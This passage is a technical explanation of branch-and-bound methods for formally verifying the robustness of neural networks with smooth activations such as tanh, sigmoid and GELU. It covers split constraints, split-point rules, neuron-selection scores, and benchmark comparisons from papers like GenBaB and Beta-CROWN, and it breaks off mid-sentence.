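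### Making the bound respect a split

With one input, a split of z1 shortens the range of x. A real neuron depends on many inputs, and a condition such as z ≤ p cuts diagonally through the input box. What remains is not a box, so the simple rule for minimizing A·x + c does not apply. If the verifier ignores the condition and minimizes over the full box, its bound is still valid, but it covers inputs that the subproblem should exclude.

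*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this for ReLU networks with Lagrange multipliers, which move a constraint into the quantity being minimized. For the piece with z ≤ p, the verifier adds β(z − p) to its lower bound, where β is any number that is at least 0. On every input in the piece, z − p is zero or negative, so the added term can only lower the bound, and the verifier can again minimize over the whole box. For the piece with z ≥ p, the term is β(p − z). *Beta-CROWN* needed only p = 0, while GenBaB uses the same method at other split points.

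The piece z1 ≤ −1 of the example shows the effect. Suppose that the verifier keeps the original interval [−1, 1] for z2, and with it the upper line 0.8162z2 + 0.0546. The bound on this piece is then −0.411x − 0.307. Minimized over all x in [−1, 1], it is −0.718, worse than the root bound, because the minimum falls at x = 1, which is not in the piece at all. Adding β(2x + 1) changes the bound to

(2β − 0.411)x + β − 0.307.

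With β = 0.1 the minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.418, and with β = 0.3 it is −0.195. The best choice is β = 0.206, which cancels the coefficient of x and gives −0.101, the minimum of the original line over x ≤ −0.5.

Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can improve β with a few steps of gradient ascent and stop after any step. This takes little extra computation, because the term only adds β to, or subtracts it from, the coefficient of z when the propagation passes that neuron. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the best multipliers and slopes for the bounding lines, their method gives the same bound as a linear program with the same intervals and split constraints.

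The multipliers can also reveal when a piece contains no inputs. If the verifier splits z2 at 0 within the piece z1 ≤ −1, one of the new pieces requires both x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0. The added terms are β₁(2x + 1) − β₂x. Setting β₂ = 2β₁ cancels x and leaves β₁, so the bound grows without limit as β₁ grows, and the verifier can discard the piece. With plain propagation, the verifier cannot detect the contradiction and might go on splitting an empty region.

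Avoiding a linear-programming solver allows a much larger search. On the smallest of three CIFAR-10 ReLU networks in their comparison, Wang and colleagues report that an older verifier with such a solver examined about 1,000 branches per instance in 2,368 seconds on average, and timed out on 36% of instances. Their method used the same branching rule and examined about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds, with 6% timeouts. Part of the difference is due to hardware, because the older verifier ran on CPUs, and its figures came from an earlier publication. But their method examined about 5,000 times as many branches per second, and much of its appeal is that it can use a GPU.

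### Intervals that GenBaB leaves alone

After a split, GenBaB updates only the interval of the neuron it has just split, even though the split has usually narrowed the range of many other neurons. In a network with six layers of 100 neurons, refreshing all 600 intervals could require computing up to 1,200 additional bounds for each subproblem. GenBaB uses that time to process more subproblems instead.

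Keeping the old intervals after a split leaves looser lines elsewhere in the network. In the example, with the old interval for z2, the lower bound on the piece z1 ≤ −1 reaches only −0.101, even with the best multiplier. With the refreshed interval, [−1, −0.5], it reaches +0.007 and the verifier can discard the piece. A verifier that keeps the old interval can still get there by splitting z2 at −0.5, which brings both resulting pieces to +0.007, but this takes one additional split. In a deep network, the old intervals may affect hundreds of neurons, and each one that matters needs its own split.

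One compromise, from Wang and colleagues, is to optimize the intervals of earlier neurons together with the final bound, which can give a tighter bound than a linear program that keeps its intervals fixed. The number of variables grows with the square of both depth and width, so they share variables among the neurons of a layer. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) proposes two updates for GPUs that need less computation. "Relaxed clipping" uses the linear constraints collected during the search to shrink the input box, then tightens the intervals inside the network. In the example, it would turn 2x ≤ −1 into x ≤ −0.5 and recover the bound of +0.007. "Complete clipping" optimizes the ends of the neurons' intervals directly, using a specialized procedure that adjusts one variable at a time.

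### Earlier searches: linear programs and spurious counterexamples

Some verifiers for sigmoid and tanh networks split intervals before GenBaB did. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) presents VeriNet, which also propagates linear expressions through the network but passes the resulting relaxation to a linear-programming solver. The verifier doesn't need its own multipliers for the split constraints, because the solver handles each one as another linear inequality.

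The solver also returns the point where the relaxation fails. In the example, that point is x = −1, where the relaxed margin is −0.251. The real network gives h(−1) = 0.148, so the counterexample is spurious. VeriNet starts a gradient search from such points because a real violation may be nearby. From x = −1, the search would move right and settle near x = −0.53, where h is still positive. If the search finds no violation, VeriNet splits a neuron that it estimates has a large effect on the output. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that the method is complete for ReLU but only sound for sigmoid and tanh.

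Running the tool on large networks requires a licence for Xpress, a commercial solver, according to the developers' own description in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use spurious counterexamples to choose where to refine. Their method starts with two lines around each sigmoid and uses Marabou, a verifier that handles piecewise-linear constraints by considering each linear piece in turn, to search for a violation. If Marabou finds none, the specification holds. Otherwise, the method compares each sigmoid's pre-activation and output in the proposed violation with the real curve.

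Suppose a sigmoid has the interval [−4, 4] and the proposed violation gives it pre-activation 1 and output 0.6. The sigmoid's true output at 1 is 0.731, so the point lies below the curve. The method adds a lower bound made of two segments that meet on the curve at (1, 0.731). The right segment can be the chord to the endpoint, with slope 0.084. The left segment needs a slope of at least 0.236 to stay under the curve. The new bound excludes the spurious point and is valid on the whole interval. Marabou may now have to consider the two sides of 1 separately, so the counterexample in effect determines a split point.

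Adding such a bound for every sigmoid that is off its curve can overload the solver, so Wu and colleagues add at most 30 in the first round and double the limit each round. They also ran a small test on ten MNIST instances in which the limit grew by half each round. The verifier solved all ten instances with a starting limit of 10, eight with 30, and seven with 50. Larger limits needed fewer rounds, but each round was harder. On CIFAR-10, changing the starting limit did not affect the number solved, so the best setting depends on the problem.

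In their main application, a generative network feeds images to the classifier. The generator makes realistic changes to an image, such as shear or fog, and a number δ limits the size of the change. All 784 outputs of the MNIST generator are sigmoids. For one pair of networks, propagation alone certified shear up to an average δ of 0.104. Letting Marabou search over the piecewise-linear parts, with the sigmoid lines fixed, raised this to 0.139, and refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157. Verification took 84 seconds on average with refinement and 8 seconds without it. Refinement improved the result for all ten pairs of networks, though for some the improvement was small compared with the variation between images.

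Shmuel and Katz later extended Marabou with bounds that link two or three neurons at once, which can exclude combinations of values that separate bounds allow. They used these bounds only in the first round of tightening, before any split. On a network with LeakyReLU (a ReLU with a small slope on its negative side) and sigmoid neurons, this raised the number of queries Marabou solved from 18 to 27 out of 36. Tighter bounds before the first split can therefore replace much of the later splitting.

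### What splitting added on handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on eight sigmoid and tanh networks trained on MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks and the values of ε came from earlier work. In the names below, 6×100 means six layers with 100 neurons each, and ConvSmall is a small convolutional network. Each verifier was run on the first 100 test images to prove robustness. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any sound verifier can prove robust.

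| Network | ε | VeriNet | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall | 0.014 | – | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 31 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 30 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 16 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
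| Tanh ConvSmall | 0.005 | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |

α,β-CROWN without splitting and GenBaB compute bounds the same way, so comparing them shows the effect of splitting most clearly. Splitting raised the number of proofs from 553 to 585. Without it, another 213 images had neither a proof nor a counterexample, and splitting settled about 15% of them. Nearly all the gain came from four of the eight networks.

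On Sigmoid 9×100 and Tanh 6×100, splitting verified no additional images, leaving the counts at 62 and 65. Shi and colleagues attribute this to root bounds that were too loose on the remaining images, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness. If a root bound is far below zero, each split recovers only a small part of the deficit while the number of pieces doubles. Interval splitting works best when the root bound is already close to zero, as in the example, where the deficit was only 0.251 and came entirely from two neurons.

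Comparisons with other tools are less certain. Shi and colleagues ran VeriNet themselves but have no ConvSmall results for it because they could not get a licence for the solver. They copied other figures from earlier papers. PRIMA, which bounds groups of neurons together, proved 73 images for Sigmoid 6×200 in its developers' experiments but 65 when Wu and colleagues ran it, so differences of a few images between separately run tools mean little. The refinement of Wu and colleagues proved 65, 75 and 63 images on Sigmoid 6×100, 6×200 and ConvSmall. GenBaB's lead on ConvSmall, 92 to 63, is too large for such variation to explain. Wu and colleagues reported 96 for Sigmoid 9×100, which is doubtful because it exceeds the upper limit of 92.

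### Splitting the input box instead

A verifier can also split the input box instead of the neurons' pre-activation intervals. Each piece is still a box, so the simple minimization rule works without multipliers. The verifier recomputes every pre-activation interval from the smaller box, which tightens the bounding lines throughout the network. In the example, splitting x at 0, −0.5 and −0.25 gives the same pieces and bounds as the table above, so splitting neurons has no obvious advantage when there is only one input.

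Input splitting suits problems with few inputs, but image verifiers split neurons because images have too many inputs. Halving every side of a four-dimensional box gives 16 smaller boxes. The input box around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so halving every side gives 2^3072 boxes. Halving only one side achieves very little. If a first-layer neuron weights all the inputs equally, its interval narrows by about 0.016%, whereas splitting the neuron in the middle halves its interval in one step.

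Control problems often have few inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN splits the input region for such problems. The simplest rule cuts the longest side of the box. A better rule cuts along the input to which the linear bound, already computed during propagation, is most sensitive, because cutting a long side is a poor choice if the margin hardly depends on that input.

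Even with few inputs, it can help to split quantities inside the computation. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify feedback systems, in which a neural network repeatedly reads the state of a machine and chooses its next action. Their verifier, CLIPPER, unrolls all the time steps into one computation and can split the initial state, a later state, or the pre-activation of a neuron in the network. The states in their benchmarks have only 2 to 12 variables, but errors accumulate over as many as 50 steps.

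One experiment compared splitting only the initial state, which is the input, with a search that could also split later states. Both searches stopped at 96 pieces. On a unicycle model with four state variables, splitting only the initial state took 86 seconds instead of 108, but the final region that the verifier could not rule out was 1.4 times as large. On an attitude-control problem with six variables, it took 2,272 seconds instead of 2,619, and the region was 1.7 times as large. The experiment did not compare input splits with neuron splits directly, but it shows that having few inputs is not enough reason to split only the inputs when the computation is long.

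A verifier can also choose case by case between splitting an input and splitting a group of neurons. *BernBRS* (2026), a tool for networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials, does this by estimating how much each split would reduce the gap in its bounds. For a group, it uses sampled values to find a narrow central interval for each neuron. Cutting each of p neurons into a low, a central and a high part would normally create 3^p combinations, but BernBRS nests the cuts so that they create at most 2p + 1 pieces. For five neurons, that is at most 11 pieces instead of 243.

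## Choosing the point at which to split

After picking a neuron, a verifier must choose a point p at which to split the neuron's interval [l, u]. Any p strictly between l and u is sound, so a bad choice slows verification but can't produce a false proof. Smooth activations have no natural split point like ReLU's at 0, and tools use several different rules.

### The midpoint and the inflection point

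The simplest rule is to split at the midpoint, (l + u)/2. It requires no knowledge of the curve, and it guarantees that the pieces keep shrinking, which affects whether the search ends. All three splits in the earlier search were at midpoints.

The midpoint is also the best choice wherever the curve's second derivative has constant size M. The chord and the tangent parallel to it are then M·w²/8 apart on a piece of width w, so the area between them is M·w³/8. Two pieces of widths w₁ and w₂ leave a total area of M(w₁³ + w₂³)/8, which is smallest when the widths are equal. Splitting at the midpoint therefore reduces the area to a quarter of the original.

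For an S-shaped curve, the inflection point seems a natural place to split, like ReLU's corner. Splitting there makes one piece convex and the other concave, so both are simple to bound. But the rule can split each neuron only once, since neither piece has an inflection point inside it. It also can't split an interval that excludes the inflection point, such as [1, 3] for the sigmoid.

It can also be a poor choice for the one split it provides. An example is tanh on [−1, 3], where we measure the area between the upper and lower lines. On a convex or concave piece, the lines are the chord and the tangent parallel to it. On an S-shaped piece, they are the tangent lines from the envelopes, extended across the piece.

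| Split point | Area on the left piece | Area on the right piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.02 |
| 0 (inflection point) | 0.08 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| 1 (midpoint) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Nearly all the area left by the split at 0 is on [0, 3]. Tanh climbs steeply there until about 1 and then flattens, so the chord runs as much as 0.436 below the curve. Splitting at the midpoint, 1, separates the steep part from the flat part. The left piece, [−1, 1], is still S-shaped, but tanh is almost straight around 0, so the two lines are only 0.109 apart. A split at the inflection point does little to divide the curved part of tanh because the curve bends least there.

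The result doesn't depend on the choice of tangents. With the tangents that leave the least area, the total area is 1.30 when splitting at the inflection point and 0.39 when splitting at the midpoint.

### Splitting where the relaxed solution lies

Unlike either of these rules, general global-optimization solvers use the point at which the relaxation reaches its minimum. If the relaxed margin is negative at some pre-activation value z* but the true margin there is positive, the relaxation is too loose at z*, so it makes sense to split at or near z*.

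*BARON User Manual* (Sahinidis, 2026) illustrates the reasoning behind the choice of split point in BARON, a commercial solver. A convex underestimator of a curve typically touches the curve at the ends of its interval and leaves a gap inside. After a split, the underestimators of both pieces touch the curve at the split point, so the gap there disappears. BARON can split at the relaxed solution (called ω-branching), at the midpoint, or at a weighted average of the two, though the manual does not give the weight. By default, BARON uses a dynamic strategy.

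This argument is weaker for verifiers that bound the activation with one straight line above and one below. The chord touches the curve at the split point, but the tangent on the other side of the curve usually doesn't, so some error can remain where the relaxation failed.

SCIP, a solver for problems with integer variables and nonlinear constraints, documents its rule in full. When no other part of the program suggests a split point for a continuous variable, it computes

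p = λ(l + u)/2 + (1 − λ)z*.

SCIP sets λ to 0.75 by default, so the midpoint gets three quarters of the weight. Once the interval is less than half its original width, SCIP multiplies λ by the ratio of the current width to the original width, which gives the relaxed solution more influence. It also keeps p at least 20% of the interval's width away from either end. Without this limit, a relaxed solution at or near an endpoint could produce one tiny piece and one almost as long as the interval being split.

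The example network, h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.35, needs this protection because its relaxed minimum is at x = −1, where z1 is at its endpoint −2. The formula gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5. Splitting z1 there, and updating the other intervals as before, gives a lower bound of −0.005 on [−2, −0.5] and +0.133 on [−0.5, 2]. The midpoint split at 0 left a bound of −0.135, so the blended rule's first split tightens the bound much more.

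The blended rule then loses this advantage. On [−2, −0.5], the relaxed minimum is at the right end. This interval is 37.5% as wide as the original, so λ drops to 0.281 and the formula gives −0.711. That is too close to the end, so the limit moves the cut to −0.8. The bound on [−2, −0.8] is still about −0.007. It is slightly lower than the bound on the longer piece because the tangent parallel to the chord isn't the best line for h. A third split, at −1.04, completes the proof, so the blended rule needs as many splits as the midpoint rule.

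Two splits would have been enough, but neither rule finds them. Cutting at −0.5 and then at −1 leaves [−2, −1], [−1, −0.5] and [−0.5, 2], all with positive bounds.

### GenBaB's precomputed points

Shi and colleagues choose the split point by how closely the new lines would fit the curve. Their tightness loss is the area between the lines, added up over both pieces:

P(l, u, p) = ∫ₗᵖ (U₁(z) − L₁(z)) dz + ∫ₚᵘ (U₂(z) − L₂(z)) dz.

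U₁ and L₁ are the upper and lower lines on [l, p], and U₂ and L₂ are those on [p, u]. All four lines change with p. The totals for tanh above are this loss computed with the lines used there.

Minimizing the loss anew at every split would slow the search down. But the loss depends only on the activation function and the two ends of the interval, so GenBaB does the work in advance:

1. Go through the pairs l < u on a grid from −5 to 5, with a step of 0.01.
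2. For each pair, compute the loss at a series of candidate points, also 0.01 apart, and keep the point with the lowest loss.
3. Store that point in a lookup table under l and u.
4. During verification, find the stored pair closest to the neuron's actual interval and use its split point.
5. If this gives no valid point, split at the midpoint.

The last step covers intervals such as [6, 8], which contain no stored point. Rounding to the nearest pair doesn't affect soundness, because the table affects only where the interval is split, and the verifier computes new bounding lines for the actual pieces.

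Building the table took 49 seconds for sigmoid, 55 for tanh, 82 for GELU and 112 for sine. Shi and colleagues build it once per model and reuse it for every image, so the added time is negligible. The table takes up about 4 MB, which is what 1,001 × 1,001 four-byte numbers would occupy.

The method also handles operations with several inputs, such as multiplication, by integrating the gap over all the inputs. If one value feeds several nonlinear operations, as in an LSTM, GenBaB adds up their losses and picks one split point for all of them. Precomputation took 761 seconds for an LSTM and 746 seconds for a Vision Transformer.

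Memory grows faster than time as operations take more inputs. A table for multiplication must cover four interval ends instead of two, and takes up 800 MB even with a coarser step of 0.1. For operations with more inputs, Shi and colleagues suggest a coarser grid or a small neural network that predicts the split point. An inaccurate prediction would still be safe as long as the program keeps the split point inside the interval.

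### How much the precomputed points help

To isolate the effect of the split point, Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB twice on CIFAR-10, once with midpoints and once with the precomputed points. Both runs used the same score, BBPS, to choose which neurons to split. They tested up to 100 images per network, excluding any that basic bound propagation had already proved robust or for which an attack had found a counterexample. For each activation, the table gives the number of images proved robust on the smallest network (four layers of 100 neurons) and the total across all networks with that activation.

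| Activation | 4×100, midpoint | 4×100, precomputed | All networks, midpoint | All networks, precomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (4 networks) | 57 | 58 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh (2 networks) | 48 | 49 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine (3 networks) | 56 | 60 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU (3 networks) | 74 | 82 | 169 | 186 |

The precomputed points did not reduce the count on any of the twelve networks. For GELU they raised it by about 10%, with gains on all three networks. For sigmoid and tanh, no network gained more than one image. A difference that small could come from a single image that the verifier finishes just before or just after the time limit.

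The shape of the curve explains much of the difference. For tanh on [−1, 3], the loss is smallest near p = 1.06, where the area is 0.400. The midpoint leaves 0.403, so a perfect choice saves less than 1%. For GELU on the same interval, the choice matters far more:

| Split point for GELU on [−1, 3] | Total area |
|---|---|
| 1.41 (inflection point, √2) | 1.14 |
| 1 (midpoint) | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.43 |
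| 0.27 (lowest loss) | 0.33 |

GELU bends most sharply at 0 and is nearly straight a few units away on either side. If an interval extends much further to one side of 0 than to the other, its midpoint falls on a nearly straight stretch and leaves most of the bend in one piece. The inflection point is an even worse choice here because it leaves the whole bend between −1 and √2 in one piece.

Tanh can have the same problem when an interval reaches far into its flat tail. On [−1, 5], splitting at the midpoint, 2, leaves an area of 1.17, while splitting at 1.3 leaves 0.67. The small gains on the sigmoid and tanh networks suggest that such intervals were rare there or had little effect on the final bound.

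### What the tightness loss leaves out

A smaller area doesn't always give a better bound on h. The loss includes the gap on both sides of the curve, but the bound on h in the example uses only the lower line for tanh(z1). The loss also weights every value of z equally, but h comes close to zero only around x = −0.53, where z1 is about −1.06.

As a result, the loss can favour the wrong point. For tanh on [−2, 2], the total area is 1.13 after a split at 0 and 1.37 after a split at −0.5, so the loss favours 0. But splitting at −0.5 is much better for the margin, with a lowest bound of −0.005 instead of −0.135.

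A verifier could avoid this error by computing the bound on h for each candidate point, but each candidate would require two propagations, one for each piece. Trying 100 points for one neuron would take about as much bound computation as 100 ordinary splits. GenBaB uses a less relevant measure so that it can look up a point in almost no time.

The loss is also computed for fixed bounding lines, but α,β-CROWN can later adjust their slopes to improve the final bound. The lines in the proof may therefore differ from the ones used to choose the split point. A split point that leaves a large area between the initial lines may be a good choice after this tuning, and the table cannot reflect that.

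## Choosing which neuron to split

The choice of neuron, like the choice of split point, affects running time but not soundness. Splitting a neuron that has no influence on the bound replaces one unsolved subproblem with two, at least one of which is just as hard.

### Why width and gap are poor guides

The simplest rules pick the neuron with the widest pre-activation interval or the largest relaxation gap. Both use only information about the neuron itself. But a large gap has little effect on the bound if the neuron barely affects the output, or if the gap is far from the inputs where the bound is low.

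Each time the verifier replaces an activation curve with a line, it lowers the bound at an input x by |a|·d. Here a is the coefficient of the neuron's output in the linear bound on h, and d is the distance between the curve and the line at x. Adding up these losses gives

h(x) − bound(x) = |a₁|d₁ + |a₂|d₂ + …, with one term per neuron.

This is exact for a network of any depth, as long as each d is taken at the real network's pre-activation and the bound contains no multipliers from earlier splits.

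In the example network, h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.35, the two neurons have coefficients +1 and −1. The root bound has its minimum, −0.251, at x = −1, where h is 0.148. The whole difference comes from the first neuron, whose lower line is 0.398 below the curve at z1 = −2, because the second neuron's upper line touches the curve at z2 = −1.

Splitting each neuron in turn at 0, while keeping the other neuron's lines, confirms this. After z2 is split, the new upper line on [−1, 0] is the chord, which passes through the same point as the old upper line at z2 = −1. The worst piece's bound therefore stays at the root bound of −0.251. Splitting z1 raises the worst piece's bound to −0.135.

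Choosing by width or gap would also have selected z1 here, but both criteria fail if the output weights change. For 0.1·tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.75, whose true minimum is about 0.085, they still select z1, because its interval is twice as wide as that of z2 and its gap is 0.398 against 0.109. The root bound is −0.024, at x = 1. Splitting z1 at 0 leaves this bound unchanged, while splitting z2 at 0 raises the lowest bound to +0.003 and proves the specification.

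### Estimating the new bound

The surest way to compare neurons is to compute the bounds that each split would produce. With 600 neurons, that takes 1,200 propagations before the first split, so most verifiers use a score that takes less computation.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such score, BaBSR, for ReLU networks. Shi and colleagues generalized it to other activations as a baseline to compare with GenBaB. To compute the generalized score, they draw new lines for the neuron on each side of the split, propagate the bound back to the previous layer, then drop the linear terms and use only the constant.

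GenBaB's own score, Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS), keeps the linear terms and carries them straight to the input:

1. During the initial verification, store two linear functions of the input that bound each pre-activation: a_L·x + c_L ≤ z ≤ a_U·x + c_U. The verifier already has these functions, because it used them to compute the interval [l, u].
2. For a possible split, draw the neuron's new lines on each piece and substitute them into the bound on h, which gives h ≥ A·z + c. GenBaB leaves the other neurons' intervals alone after a split, so it can reuse the stored coefficients from later layers.
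3. Replace z with its stored lower function if A is positive and with its upper function if A is negative. With A⁺ = max(A, 0) and A⁻ = min(A, 0), the bound becomes

   h(x) ≥ (A⁺a_L + A⁻a_U)·x + A⁺c_L + A⁻c_U + c.

4. Minimize the right-hand side over the input box. The result is the estimated bound for that piece.

Other neurons in the same layer have terms of the same form. The table shows both scores for the example. Each split is at 0 and leaves the other neuron's lines unchanged. Each cell gives the left piece's value, then the right piece's.

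| Score | Split z1 | Split z2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 0.013, 0.295 | 0.151, 0.069 |
| BBPS | −0.135, 0.148 | −0.251, −0.332 |
| Actual bound | −0.135, 0.295 | −0.251, 0.069 |

If the verifier judges each split by its worse piece and compares only the constants, it chooses z2, which is the useless split. Dropping the linear term here means evaluating the bound at x = 0, although its minimum is at x = −1. If the verifier judges each split by its better piece, as in the original ReLU score, it chooses z1 using the constants, and with BBPS it chooses z1 in both cases.

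BBPS is still only an estimate. It minimizes over the whole input box without a multiplier for the new split, so two of its values in the table are too low. The error can be much larger. For the piece z1 ≤ −1, BBPS gives −0.718, the value found earlier without a multiplier, while the best multiplier gives −0.101.

The shortcut also loses cancellation between neurons in deeper layers. Suppose two second-layer pre-activations both equal tanh(z1), with z1 in [−2, 2], and the bound contains their difference. Ordinary propagation adds the two coefficients of tanh(z1) and correctly gets zero. The shortcut subtracts one neuron's upper line from the other's lower line and gets −0.398.

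BBPS also ignores how a split narrows the intervals of later neurons. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) includes this indirect effect in its score for ReLU networks. The idea would suit smooth networks too, but only in a verifier that recomputes those intervals after a split.

### What the better score gained

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of the neuron choice by running the same search with the generalized BaBSR score and with BBPS. Both runs split at midpoints and used the same CIFAR-10 instances and time limit. The BBPS run is the midpoint run from the comparison of split points. The table gives the number of images proved robust.

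| Activation | 4×100, BaBSR | 4×100, BBPS | All networks, BaBSR | All networks, BBPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (4 networks) | 34 | 57 | 138 | 193 |
| Tanh (2 networks) | 34 | 48 | 42 | 58 |
| Sine (3 networks) | 9 | 56 | 24 | 111 |
| GELU (3 networks) | 64 | 74 | 157 | 169 |

Without splitting, the verifier verified 271 images across the twelve networks. Choosing neurons to split by their BaBSR score raised this to 361, and using BBPS instead raised it to 531. Precomputed split points added only 27 more, so on these networks the choice of neuron mattered far more than the choice of split point.

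The exception was the GELU network with four layers of 500 neurons, where the count fell from 39 to 36 with BBPS and returned to 39 with the precomputed split points. The time limit could explain a drop of only three images, but the gains on the other two GELU networks were also modest, at 10 and 5 images.

BBPS's advantage over BaBSR nearly disappears on ReLU networks. On a convolutional ReLU network with 1,000 CIFAR-10 instances, BBPS verified 46.0% and BaBSR 45.6%. Adding a backup score based on the constant in ReLU's upper bounding line brought both to 46.2%. This backup score does not suit smooth activations, because the constant in a tangent line is a poor indicator of how much a split will tighten the relaxation.

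### Trying splits before choosing

Full strong branching, a term from integer programming, means computing the actual bounds for every candidate, which is too slow for large networks. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, apply it to a shortlist instead. Their method, Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), shortlists the top neuron in each layer on each of two quickly computed scores. It then uses a fast method to bound both pieces for every shortlisted neuron, and picks the neuron whose worse piece has the highest bound. For six layers of 100 neurons, this means at most 12 candidates and 24 bounds.

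FSB was designed for ReLU, but De Palma and colleagues explain that it extends to tanh and sigmoid if the quick scores use those functions' bounding lines and the bounding method supports both functions. The shortlist is FSB's weak point, because a crude score may leave out the best neuron and FSB computes accurate bounds only for the neurons on the list.

Shi and colleagues compared FSB with BBPS on models that mix ReLU with other nonlinear operations, allowing splits only at the ReLU neurons. The two rules verified the same number of images on each of four Vision Transformers. On a power-grid benchmark, BBPS verified 21 instances and FSB 18, out of a possible 22. Letting GenBaB also split the other operations raised the power-grid count to 22 and added one or two images per transformer. The comparison doesn't show how FSB would perform when choosing among smooth neurons.

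Strong branching requires extra computation for smooth activations because each neuron has many possible split points. *Extreme Strong Branching for QCQPs* (2025) describes using binary search to find a good split point for each variable in optimization problems with quadratic constraints. A verifier with precomputed split points avoids this search and tests one point per neuron.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate neuron by trying two splits in succession. The method splits the candidate, uses a fast rule to choose a second neuron in each piece, splits again and scores the results. Each candidate requires bounds for two pieces and then four, so 15 candidates require 90 propagations. The method therefore uses lookahead only in the first five rounds of the search, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems, and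 then returns to a faster rule.

The experiments used ReLU networks. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved only two more instances than FSB in total, but it was faster on every benchmark, with an average speedup of 15% to 24% on instances that needed branching. In Marabou, the gains varied more between benchmarks. With BaBSR as the fast rule, lookahead raised the number solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235, but left it at 80 out of 120 on another. On easy problems, the extra computation can take most of the time, and one instance went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. A hard instance dropped from 538 to 66 seconds, of which lookahead took 7.

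The two-step trial and the restriction to early rounds don't depend on ReLU, but Marabou's scoring does, because it counts how many neurons become fixed as active or inactive. A smooth neuron never becomes linear in this way. A score for smooth activations could instead use the improvement in the bound on h, or the total reduction in gap weighted by each neuron's coefficient.

Marabou can also keep facts it discovers during the trials. If another neuron's pre-activation is at least 0 on both sides of a trial split, that neuron must be active throughout the subproblem. For a smooth neuron, the same argument gives a narrower interval, from the lower of the two lower ends to the higher of the two upper ends. This would tighten the lines that bound its activation without another split.

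### Locating the error at a counterexample

The sum of |a|·d suggests another score that is quick to compute. The verifier finds the input where the bound is lowest and splits the neuron that contributes most to the error there. Finding this input takes almost no extra computation, because the verifier has already minimized the final linear bound over the input box. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) builds such a rule for ReLU networks.

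The paper illustrates the rule with two ReLU neurons that have equal output weights. The first has the interval [−2, 18] and pre-activation 8 at the chosen input, where its upper line is 1 above the curve. The second has the interval [−4, 4] and pre-activation 0, where its upper line is 2 above the curve. The rule splits the second neuron, even though its interval is narrower, because it causes twice the error at the point where the proof fails.

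Li and colleagues count the error only when the coefficient is negative, which is when the bound uses ReLU's upper line. They reserve splitting for this error because the upper line is a fixed chord, whereas α,β-CROWN can reduce the lower line's error by tuning its slope. In tests on three CIFAR-10 networks, counting only the upper line's error instead of both lines' errors cut the average number of branches by 83% to 99% on instances that both versions solved.

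The comparison with other rules is more mixed. The table gives the mean number of branches per instance, with the mean time in brackets.

| CIFAR-10 network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |

A few hard instances dominate these means. On the wide network, the counterexample-guided rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of instances, yet its mean was higher. Basing the choice on a single input makes it precise, but the lowest point may move elsewhere after the split.

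Multiplying the coefficient by the error works for any curve. In the example, it correctly ranks z1 above z2, with scores of 0.398 and 0. Ignoring positive coefficients does not work for every curve. In the example, it would give both neurons a score of 0, since z1 has a positive coefficient and z2 has no error at x = −1. When a tanh interval contains the inflection point well inside it, the verifier can tune the lines on both sides, so there is no reason to treat the sides differently. On a concave piece, the fixed chord is below the curve, whereas for ReLU it is above. GELU is closer to ReLU because, whenever its interval contains 0, the upper line is a chord and the lower line is a tunable tangent. Ignoring positive coefficients could therefore work directly for those GELU neurons, though the experiments did not test this.

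The coefficients must come from the linear bound, not from the gradient of the real network. When Li and colleagues used the real gradient instead, the mean number of branches on the deep network rose from 8 to about 311,000. An inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero, so the rule leaves out any effect that earlier neurons have through it. A saturated tanh causes a milder form of this problem. At z1 = −2 its slope is only 0.07, while the lower bounding line over [−2, 2] has slope 0.58.

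### Violations and pseudocosts in global solvers

General global-optimization solvers must also choose which variable to split. According to *Learning in Spatial Branching* (2024), the two main approaches are to adapt strong branching from integer programming and to choose variables that contribute to violated nonlinear constraints. SCIP combines elements of both (*The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0*, 2021).

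Its violation score measures how far the relaxed solution is from the true curve. If the relaxation assigns the value w to an activation whose true value is f(z), the score is

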